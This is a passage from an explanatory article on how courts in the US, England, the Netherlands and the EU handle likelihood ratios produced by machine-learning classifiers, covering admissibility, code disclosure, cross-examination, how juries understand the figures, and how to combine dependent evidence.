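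Many classifiers are too complex for anyone to explain how they reached a particular score. Under the note, a judge should usually find that such a process has not been shown to be reliable, but the proponent could overcome this with validation studies and an expert who describes the training. This is the realistic route for LR systems built on neural networks, because an expert can measure how often a score occurs under each hypothesis without knowing how the network produced it.

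If a judge admits the output and no expert testifies at trial, the other side has nobody to cross-examine. The note therefore suggests telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can contain errors and that they should not assume it is reliable just because it came from a machine.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided that the changes were large enough to require a second round of publication, but that it would first consult technical experts and lawyers. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists the next meeting for 15 October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, written for the symposium planned for that month, includes the basic question of whether any new rule is needed.

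Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. The Standing Committee, which decides whether drafts go forward, meets on 5 January 2027. For now, Rule 702 governs an LR that an expert presents, and no federal rule specifically covers AI output presented without an expert.

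### When the judge needs posterior odds

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Under the present rule, testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video may be enough to send it to the jury.

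A detector's LR would be relevant to this decision but could not settle it, because the probability of fabrication also depends on the prior odds, which the judge has to supply. Suppose a detector gives an LR of 20 in favour of fabrication, and the judge starts with odds of 1 to 50 that the video is fake. The posterior odds are 0.4, so the probability of fabrication is about 29% and the video is still probably authentic. If other evidence had already raised the odds to 1 to 5, the same LR would make fabrication 80% probable.

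The need for this rule is also disputed. Fifteen of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The Department of Justice asked how anyone could make the initial showing if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested that it might help to show that a file originated on a particular device. That would be a separate finding with its own LR.

### England and Wales

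English criminal courts require expert evidence to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, judges should consider factors such as the quality of the data, the validity of the methods and whether the opinion properly accounts for uncertainty. These factors suit a likelihood ratio better than a single error rate because the expert can discuss calibration and sample size without choosing a threshold.

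The Court of Appeal's 2010 decision in *R v T* is a larger obstacle. An expert had compared a shoe mark with a pair of Nike trainers and multiplied figures for features such as pattern, size and wear to get an LR of about 100. In the report, the expert described the support only as "moderate" and did not show the calculation. The court quashed the conviction. It found the footwear data too uncertain for such a calculation, and held that experts should not use the formula outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base.

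Many statisticians criticised the ruling because a verbal opinion about the shoe mark depends on the same uncertain frequencies. The ruling could still allow evidence from a classifier with good validation data. An expert would have to argue that known cases under the right conditions provide the firm base that the shoe data lacked, and would be wise to show the full calculation in the report.

The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, requires validation for the forensic activities it covers. A breach doesn't automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take it into account. A defence lawyer can therefore use the code to challenge an LR without proving that it is wrong.

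Until its repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Courts now presume that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on this presumption in January 2025, after hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongfully convicted based on the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system.

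Restoring the old requirement to prove that the computer ran correctly would not be enough for a classifier, which also needs to be validated for the case. In the earlier example of traffic noise, the software worked as its developers intended, but its LRs were about 400 times too low because the laboratory had calibrated it on clear recordings.

### The Netherlands and the European Union

Dutch criminal courts have no jury, so the judges who decide whether evidence is reliable also decide the case. In a 1998 judgment about a shoemaker who had testified as an expert on footprints, the Dutch Supreme Court held that if the defence challenges an expert's method, the court must respond by examining what the method is, why the expert considers it reliable and whether the expert is competent to apply it. A challenge to a likelihood ratio therefore tends to affect the reasons in the judgment, whereas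 an American court might exclude the evidence before trial. This gives Dutch judges more opportunity to ask for another calculation, but they have already seen the number when they decide whether to rely on it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems but leaves the admissibility of evidence to national law. It lists AI systems as high-risk if law-enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Developers of high-risk systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, declare the system's accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

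It is debatable whether the phrase "reliability of evidence" covers an LR system, because a phone classifier assesses how strongly the step counts support one account over another, not whether the counts are reliable. A cautious developer would assume that the Act applies, since a laboratory needs representative data and records of each run for validation anyway. But compliance would not establish that an LR is right for a particular case, because a developer can meet general duties about data and accuracy without testing the conditions of the disputed recording.

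## What the opposing side can examine and challenge

An LR can be wrong even after a judge has admitted it. Suppose an expert reports an LR of 11 for driving. The defence obtains the calibration mapping, which has an intercept of −0.29 and a slope of 0.5, and learns that the software gave the two classes equal weight when it fitted the line. The phone's score was 4, so the log LR is −0.29 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.71 and the LR is 5.5. The laboratory got 11 because it divided by the odds of driving in its calibration data, which were 100 minutes of driving to 200 of sitting, although the equal weights had already removed the effect of those odds. The defence can find this mistake with a calculator if it has the score, the mapping and the class weights, but it cannot find it from a report that gives only the LR.

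### What to ask for

| Item | Questions it lets the opponent ask |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of H1 and H2 | Does H2 match the defendant's account? What would the LR be if someone else had the phone? |
| The training, calibration and validation data, and their origin | How many people do the data come from? Are any of them like the defendant? Did anyone appear in two sets? |
| The software version and settings | Did the laboratory validate this version, with these settings? |
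| The calibration mapping, its scores and any bounds | Does the score in the case really give this LR? How many H2 examples scored nearby? |
| Validation results near the reported LR | How often did LRs of about this size occur under each hypothesis? |
| The case files and a working copy of the system | Does the same input give the same LR? How far does the LR move with another population or model? |

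The defence often has no part in choosing H2. Some critics of DNA software argue that an LR based on the laboratory's idea of a defence usurps the jury's function and conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci (2025), in *Algorithms on Trial*, replies that these critics misunderstand both the expert's role and the presumption. Either way, the defence can propose a different H2 and ask for a new calculation.

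Validation results for LRs near the reported one are more useful than an overall Cllr. Suppose the reported LR is 90, and the defence asks how many validation cases had LRs between 30 and 300. The answer is 60 of 200 driving minutes (30%) and 3 of 600 sitting minutes (0.5%), so LRs in that range were 60 times as common under H1. One more sitting minute in that range would have reduced the ratio to 45. If all three sitting minutes came from one volunteer, the laboratory knows very little about how often other people would get such an LR.

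### Trade secrets and source code

Developers often refuse to disclose a program's source code because they regard it as a trade secret. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania court denied the defence access to the code of the DNA program TrueAllele. According to Criminal Legal News, the court reasoned that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. The court also worried that nobody could market the program if the code were free, according to Garrett and Rudin's *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024).

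New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool shows the risk of relying on validation studies alone. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the program's code, and Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, examined it for the defence. Adams found coding errors and discovered that the program did not implement the methods used in its own validation studies. The city later stopped using the tool.

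That history influenced the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), another dispute about TrueAllele. One group supporting the defence pointed out that the version used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. The court granted access to the code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which limits who may see them. It required the defence to show a "particularized need" and said judges should consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific the request is, whether an order can protect the company, and anything else particular to the case.

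TrueAllele's developer had offered to let the defence expert read the code under video surveillance and take notes by hand, but not run it. Breaching these terms would bring an automatic fine of $1 million. The program has about 170,000 lines, and the developer's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

The judges also cited errors that analysts had found in a rival program, STRmix. The STRmix team (2021) responded that some statements about the program in the supporting briefs were incorrect, so the New York program is the safer example.

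By contrast, New York's highest court held the following year in *People v. Wakefield* that the defence was not entitled to TrueAllele's code, either for the admissibility hearing or to confront the witnesses. A concurring opinion suggested that a court could order protected access in a future case (New York Appellate Digest, 2022).

The most recent of these rulings is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Police investigating a murder had run an Instagram photo through a face-recognition program. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, and another returned pictures of him in the first five places. Prosecutors did not plan to use the searches at trial, but the court held that they must still identify the program and its version, provide available information on error rates, and disclose how police used the program, including any edits to the photo.

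In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a lower New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to disclose 13 items about a face search, including source code. The state's Supreme Court later refused to make that list a checklist for every case. It postponed deciding whether Miles could have access to the code, partly because the defence did not yet know whether it needed the code. In an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, Lesley (2026) calls the treatment of proprietary information a loophole and points to an Idaho law that bars trade-secret claims for tools that assess defendants' risk before trial.

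The 13 items would not be enough to test a likelihood ratio (LR) because they do not include calibration data. A face search produces a ranking and perhaps a similarity score, so the police had no LR to calibrate.

### What code review can find in a trained model

People write the code that trains a classifier, but the classifier's behaviour depends largely on its parameters, the numbers it learns from data. A code review can find that the program divides out the prior odds twice, puts one person's recordings in two data sets or applies the wrong bound, but it can't show what the classifier has learned.

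*From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) gives the well-known example of a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because its training photos showed the wolves in snow. A reviewer could discover this by looking at the training photos or by testing the classifier on a husky in snow. Reading the code would not reveal it, and the parameters are a long list of numbers.

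The defence can test a voice system in a similar way. If it suspects that phone compression raised the score, its expert can record 50 other people on the same kind of phone and compare those recordings with the disputed call. If many of them also score high, the original score is weak evidence of who was speaking. The expert needs a working copy of the system for this test, but not the source code. An inspection that lets the expert read the code but not run it would therefore be almost useless for a neural network.

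### Opaque and interpretable models

Garrett and Rudin argue that defendants should have a right to a model that is interpretable, or a "glass box", meaning that a person can trace its decisions step by step. One of their examples is a scorecard that New Mexico used to predict new criminal activity. It adds 2 points for a person aged 22 or under and 3 for a pending charge, and the total can reach 13. A lawyer can spot a wrong age on the form and see that the current charge adds no points, which a judge might not expect.

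Interpretable models differ from "explainable" AI, in which a second method is meant to describe what an opaque model did. These descriptions can be wrong, and different methods often give conflicting ones. They also tend to be wrong in close cases, where a court most needs them.

Their legal argument starts from due process, which entitles the defence to evidence it could use to challenge a prosecution expert. They argue that when the model is opaque, the prosecution has no such evidence to hand over. They would allow an opaque model only if the government could justify its use.

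In *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) argue that developers do understand their own machine-learning systems. Laboratories can share the data and software and describe the algorithms exactly, whereas an examiner's subjective judgement is opaque and hard to validate. In their view, jurors need to know whether the system has been validated under conditions like those of the case and whether it worked well enough, but they don't need to understand the method.

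Part of this disagreement is about what "understand" means. Developers can know exactly how they trained a network but not why it gave one pair of voices a high score. Durán and colleagues, who include staff of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, concede that nobody can tell what the individual parameters of a deep network represent. They argue that a court can still have good reason to believe its LR, based on technical tests, scientific knowledge about the evidence and acceptance by qualified practitioners. They don't think high accuracy alone is enough. A 2016 study reported about 95% accuracy in sorting criminals from non-criminals by their faces, but no scientific theory supports the idea that faces reveal criminality.

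The three judges Swofford and Champod (2022) interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* were also divided over opaque algorithms. Two were concerned about them but would not exclude them in every case, while the third would exclude a result if nobody could explain the system's design.

The case for a right to interpretable models is much stronger if they are as accurate as opaque ones. Garrett and Rudin say it is a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, and cite research in which such models matched opaque ones on difficult benchmark data. Babic and Cohen (2023) maintain that interpretable models involve real trade-offs in performance. Durán and colleagues say that most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and suitable for calculating LRs.

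In the iPhone study, a single decision tree, which a person can follow if it is small, was nearly as accurate as the other classifiers but had a much worse Cllr. Calibrating on scores from the training data may have widened the gap in Cllr, so a fair test would calibrate both kinds of model on scores from data not used in training.

For data such as steps and floors climbed, a laboratory should test an interpretable model against an opaque one and report both results. If the interpretable model does about as well, the laboratory has little reason to use the opaque one. For faces and voices, banning opaque models would probably make courts rely again on examiners who compare by eye or ear, and their judgement is harder to test. Interpretable models also need validation, because even a simple scorecard will give misleading LRs if the laboratory calibrates it on the wrong population.

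### Why a machine cannot be cross-examined

A lawyer can ask a witness about eyesight, memory or a reason to lie, and can press for a better answer. A classifier has no memory or motives to ask about, and it outputs only scores. The lawyer's expert can change the input and see how the score changes, but someone has to run that experiment before the trial. A chatbot would produce an answer, but its explanation of why it named a suspect could be as unreliable as the original statement.

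Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that evidence rules give parties too few ways to challenge sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. These sources include machines, animals and people absent from the trial.

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), this right has covered "testimonial" statements, roughly those made to provide evidence for a trial. The Supreme Court has held that a forensic analyst's report can be testimonial but has implied that a raw machine printout might not be. In an earlier appeal in the *Wakefield* case, a New York court held that TrueAllele's report was testimonial but that the software's source code was not the declarant (whoever makes the statement). The court treated Perlin as the declarant, and the defence had been able to cross-examine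 him.

Coleman (2026) argues in *Human Confrontation* that disclosing code cannot satisfy this right, however reliable the machine, because dignity requires a human accuser to face the defendant. Prosecutors would have to call a "proximate witness", someone closely connected to the system. Courts would consider the person's involvement, knowledge and responsibility, and how well they could represent the system. For an LR, the analyst who chose the population and ran the software would be a natural choice. That analyst could answer most of the questions in the table above because they concern human decisions, but could not explain why a neural network gave a score of 4 instead of 3.

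### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. US courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so the rule generally stops an officer from repeating a neighbour's accusation but doesn't stop the officer from repeating one made by a chatbot.

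Bellin would close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract that Solum reproduces. Judges could still admit some of these statements under the existing hearsay framework.

A 2025 post on a Pace University blog argues that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. For example, courts may admit what someone blurts out after a shock because the person had little time to invent a story, but an AI system doesn't experience shock. Judges could instead use the residual exception in Rule 807, which admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. They would then have to decide whether the output was reliable, much as they do for expert testimony.

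| Situation | AI statements as hearsay | Rules for experts |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reads out "driving, 95%" | The judge excludes it unless an exception applies | Draft Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to establish reliability |
| An expert reports an LR | Little changes, since experts may already rely on some inadmissible material | The judge examines the data, the method and its application to the case |
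| Police use a face search only to find a suspect | No effect, because nobody offers the result at trial | No effect, for the same reason |

Bellin's proposal has the advantage of a simple default, which is that the officer's statement stays out unless the prosecution can justify it. The expert rules suit an LR better because they direct the judge to the data and the conditions of the case. The two could work together, with hearsay law keeping out casual reports of AI output and the expert rules governing anyone who wants to present it properly.

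Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) already lets a party authenticate evidence from a machine process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", but it is a weak substitute for either approach. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) found only 19 federal opinions that discussed authentication under the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in just two of those cases.

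Treating AI as a declarant could also create a constitutional problem for prosecutors. If a court considered the AI's statement testimonial, a hearsay exception would not normally satisfy the right to confrontation, and the prosecution can't call the AI to testify. The court would have to accept a human witness in its place, as Coleman proposes, or exclude the statement.

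## Explaining the likelihood ratio to judges and juries

An expert who testifies about an LR has to put it into words that a juror can use. Suppose a laboratory has built a larger version of the iPhone system, and it gives the records from the minute of the collision an LR of 50 for driving against sitting at home. The expert could report it like this:

> I considered two accounts of the minute after 10.40 pm. In the first, the defendant was driving with this phone. In the second, the defendant was sitting at home with it. The phone's movement records are about 50 times as probable if the first account is true as if the second is. The probability of each account also depends on the other evidence, so the first is not necessarily 50 times as probable as the second. I calculated this figure from the records of 300 volunteers who drove and sat with the same model of phone and software version.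 I then tested the method on 200 other volunteers, using one minute of driving and one minute of sitting from each. One of the 200 sitting minutes gave a figure of 50 or more. The figure applies only to these two accounts. It could be very different if someone else had the phone or if the defendant was on a bus. I have not tested the method on phones in a dashboard holder.

The last paragraph matters most if the defence changes its account during the trial, because the court then knows it needs a new calculation.

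The wording also depends on how good the data are. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, an expert should give LRs of 10 or more to two significant figures if the data are relevant, good and plentiful. If the data are limited, the expert should give only the order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", with a verbal expression. An LR of 50 from the original iPhone study, which had 14 participants, should probably be reported as an order of magnitude. An expert who relies on experience alone should use only words and state that the opinion is based on experience.

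### Two faulty versions

> The phone data show that the defendant is 50 times more likely to have been driving than sitting at home.

This statement transposes the conditional. It puts the posterior odds at 50 to 1 regardless of the other evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 50, a juror who started at odds of 1 to 1,000 should end at 1 to 20, so the statement overstates that juror's odds by a factor of 1,000.

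> The phone data are consistent with driving and provide moderate support for it.

This version gives the jury less information, though it sounds more careful. It doesn't mention the alternative, and the records might be just as consistent with a bus ride. The Regulator lists "consistent with" among the phrases to avoid when a suspect has given no account, and the same reason applies when the suspect has given one. The statement also omits the data and doesn't define "moderate".

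The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* suggests saying that fibres provide "50 times more support" for one hypothesis than for another. This wording names both hypotheses, but a juror could easily take it to mean that the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of the first. It is safer to say that the findings are 50 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

### A number, words or a table

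Many laboratories translate LRs into words using a verbal scale, and the words for an LR of 50 depend on the scale. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) includes one that follows the guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025) contains another, for DNA laboratories in North America.

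| Scale | Words for an LR of 50 | LRs with the same words |
|---|---|---|
| ENFSI-based | Moderate support | 10 to 100 |
| SWGDAM | Limited support | 2 to 100 |
| Forensic Science Regulator | More probable | 10 to 100 |

"Moderate support" means an LR of 10 to 100 on the first scale and 100 to 10,000 on the second. A juror can't multiply prior odds by a verbal label, and the Regulator warns against converting the words back into a number. SWGDAM allows the words only alongside the number and recommends printing the whole scale in the report. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) argued against showing the whole scale, according to the 2025 review.

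A third option is to give the number with a table of what it does to different prior odds. For an LR of 50:

| Prior odds of driving | Prior probability | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 to 1 | 98% |

With the table, jurors can look up their own prior odds, so the expert doesn't have to choose them. But the last row may mislead them, because with prior odds of 1 to 1 the posterior odds equal the LR. A juror may conclude that an LR of 50 always means odds of 50 to 1. Morrison and colleagues advise against explaining Bayes' rule with prior odds of 1 for this reason. In court, a row for prior odds of 1 to 100, which gives posterior odds of 1 to 2, would be better.

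### What studies of lay understanding found

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers, published between 1996 and 2025, in which researchers gave people numerical likelihood ratios. They conclude that these studies don't show which form people understand best.

Many of the experiments measure an "effective LR", which is a participant's posterior odds divided by their prior odds. Someone who moves from odds of 1 to 10 to odds of 1 to 2 after hearing an LR of 50 has an effective LR of 5. With one possible exception, average effective LRs were closer to 1 than the LRs participants heard. The median effective LR for a stated LR of a million was often below 10. When Bali and colleagues (2021) presented evidence with an LR of 100 in three forms, the median was below 10 for each.

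Participants usually gave more weight to larger LRs, but that weight may rise in one big step rather than gradually. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), people reached about the same average probability after an LR of 5 as after one of 55. The averages for 550, 5,500 and 550,000 were higher but about equal to each other. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the step lies between 100 and 450. If so, jurors might react to an LR of 50 much as they would to an LR of 5.

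A low effective LR doesn't prove that a person misunderstood the evidence, because they may be allowing for laboratory error. Suppose a match is certain if the suspect is the source and has a one-in-a-million chance otherwise, which gives an LR of one million. A juror who thinks that laboratories wrongly report a match 1% of the time should instead use an LR of about 100. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) describes an experiment in which 541 people recruited online gave more weight to the same LRs when they were presented as DNA evidence than as shoeprint evidence.

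Some of the gap also comes from how researchers asked their questions. Seven papers gave an LR about the source of a trace but asked for the probability of guilt, which also depends on other things. Others asked for a probability between 0 and 100, which may discourage answers such as 0.1 or 99.9. Participants who answer only in whole numbers from 1 to 99 can have an effective LR of at most 9,801, even if they hear an LR of a million.

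When experts describe weak evidence in words, some people take "weak support" for the prosecution's hypothesis as support for the defence's. In a 2014 experiment by Martire and colleagues, 64% of participants who received only words made this mistake, compared with 32% of those who also saw the whole scale and 13% of those who received a number. This favours SWGDAM's advice to show the scale. SWGDAM also replaced "weak" with "limited" on its own scale, but Martire's participants had read "weak or limited", so the change may not help much. SWGDAM acknowledges this and suggests a sentence explaining that limited support for one proposition does not imply support for the other.

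Numbers may make the transposed conditional more tempting, but the evidence is mixed. Thompson and Newman showed people two statements that contained the fallacy, and Bali and colleagues showed them one. Some participants had previously received a random-match probability, the chance that an unrelated person or object would match. These are the percentages who accepted at least one faulty statement:

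| Form of the evidence | Thompson and Newman | Bali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical LR | 86% | 93% |
| Random-match probability | 78% | 74% |
| Words | 26% | 84% |

Participants may have accepted a faulty statement because it resembled the testimony they had just read. The fallacy was much less common when researchers instead inferred it from the odds or probabilities participants gave. In a 2002 study by Nance and Morris, 8% of participants given a likelihood ratio of 25 committed it.

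Nance and Morris also tested a chart of prior and posterior probabilities, similar to the table above. The median effective LR was between 4.5 and 9.0 with the number alone and between 4.1 and 5.4 with the chart, so the chart didn't bring people closer to an LR of 25. In their 2005 study, which used a much larger LR, the median was 7.0 with or without a chart. Morrison and colleagues recommend using odds, which neither chart did, so a table in odds might still work better.

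Explaining the LR helped very little in the one experiment that tested it. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert who reported an LR of 30 or 3,000. Some of the videos included an explanation of what an LR means. The results below leave out cases where prior odds of 1 made correct reasoning and the fallacy indistinguishable:

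| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective LR equal to the expert's | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Posterior odds consistent with the fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Thompson and colleagues did not consider this convincing evidence of better understanding. The explanation may have been poor, since it used an LR of 4 rather than the LR in the testimony, and its first example had prior odds of 1.

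*Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* raises a difficulty for the model statement at the start of this section. In its first experiment, with 738 participants, people distinguished strong from weak evidence better with "diagnostic information", which describes how well a method performs, than with an LR. In its second, with 499 participants, those who received both tended to discount the LR. Jurors might likewise remember that one in 200 sitting minutes reached an LR of 50 and forget the LR itself. Leaving out the test result would be worse, because jurors would then have no basis for trusting the LR.

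None of the 17 papers tested groups that deliberated, as juries do. Nor did any test verbal LRs, such as "the observations are much more probable if A were true than if B were true". The Regulator's scale consists entirely of such statements, so its effect on jurors is largely unknown.

Morrison and colleagues still recommend that future research focus on numerical likelihood ratios, because verbal expressions of their strength have no fixed meaning without the numbers. This argument rests on logic rather than evidence about jurors, but it is enough to justify making the number the main statement in a report. An expert can add the full verbal scale and a table of odds, but shouldn't assume that either will make jurors use the number correctly.

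### When several findings point the same way

Jurors often hear more than one LR. If two findings are independent under each hypothesis, the combined LR is the product of the separate ones. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) explains this with repeated draws from a box of balls. The LRs must also compare the same two hypotheses. An LR of 50 for driving rather than sitting at home can't be multiplied by an LR of 40 for whether paint on the bicycle came from the defendant's car.

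For two findings A and B, the general formula is

combined LR = P(A, B | H1) / P(A, B | H2) = LR for A × [P(B | A, H1) / P(B | A, H2)]

The second factor measures how much B adds once A is known. If A and B are independent under each hypothesis, this factor equals the ordinary LR for B.

Suppose the laboratory runs two classifiers on the same minute of phone data. The first uses mainly steps and distance, and the second uses mainly the phone's own record of the type of motion. Each gives a high or a low result. The laboratory tests both on 1,000 minutes of driving and 1,000 minutes of sitting, each from a different person:

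| Result | Driving minutes | Sitting minutes | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier high | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| Second classifier high | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Both high, expected if independent | 200 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Both high, as counted | 360 | 6 | 60 |

Multiplying the two LRs gives 1,000, but the combined LR calculated from the counts is 60. The classifiers often make the same mistakes because they use the same sensor data. Someone who jiggles a leg while sitting, for example, might mislead both. Of the 10 sitting minutes that misled the first classifier, 6 also misled the second. The second result therefore multiplies the LR by only 0.72 / 0.6, or 1.2. For a juror with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, an LR of 1,000 gives driving a probability of 50%, while an LR of 60 gives it a probability of about 6%.

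The LR of 60 depends on only six sitting minutes, so the laboratory should apply its usual limits to it. If the classifiers output continuous scores, logistic-regression fusion can estimate the combined LR directly.

Multiplying dependent LRs can also understate the evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) describes a case in which six DNA markers are used to assess whether the DNA is of Samoan origin. The product of the six LRs is 163, but the exact LR is 302. The markers are dependent because the people involved may belong to different subpopulations. *Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009) traces this kind of error to the order of calculation. The product rule averages over the unknown subpopulation separately for each marker and then multiplies, when it should multiply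 first and then average. In phone data, the unknown could be where the person carried the phone.

An expert who multiplies the LRs for separate findings can't say whether the result understates or overstates the strength of the evidence without studying how the findings depend on each other. If two findings have LRs of 50 and 20 but a combined LR of 60, a juror who hears only the separate LRs can't work out the combined one. *Combining multiple pieces of evidence using a lower bound for the LR* (2018) points out that reporting separate LRs loses the information about dependence and leaves the potentially difficult step of combining them to others. The thesis *Combining forensic evidence* advises experts to combine the findings themselves if that information would otherwise be lost.

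De Koeijer, Sjerps and colleagues (2020) propose "evidence schemes" to make the process of combining findings from different disciplines clearer (*Combining evidence in complex cases a practical approach to interdisciplinary casework*). The University of Dundee's *Combining evidence* recommends graphical models, which are diagrams that link the findings to the hypotheses and show which dependencies the calculation must include. The Regulator cautions that an expert who combines disciplines normally needs experience in each, and should consider whether the result intrudes on the court's role.

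Combining the two phone classifiers raises no such difficulty, because one laboratory has all the data. The laboratory should report the single LR of 60 and explain that both classifiers used the same records. If it has too few known cases to estimate a combined LR, it should report the LR from the classifier it chose before seeing the results. It should also disclose the other LR and tell the court not to multiply the two.
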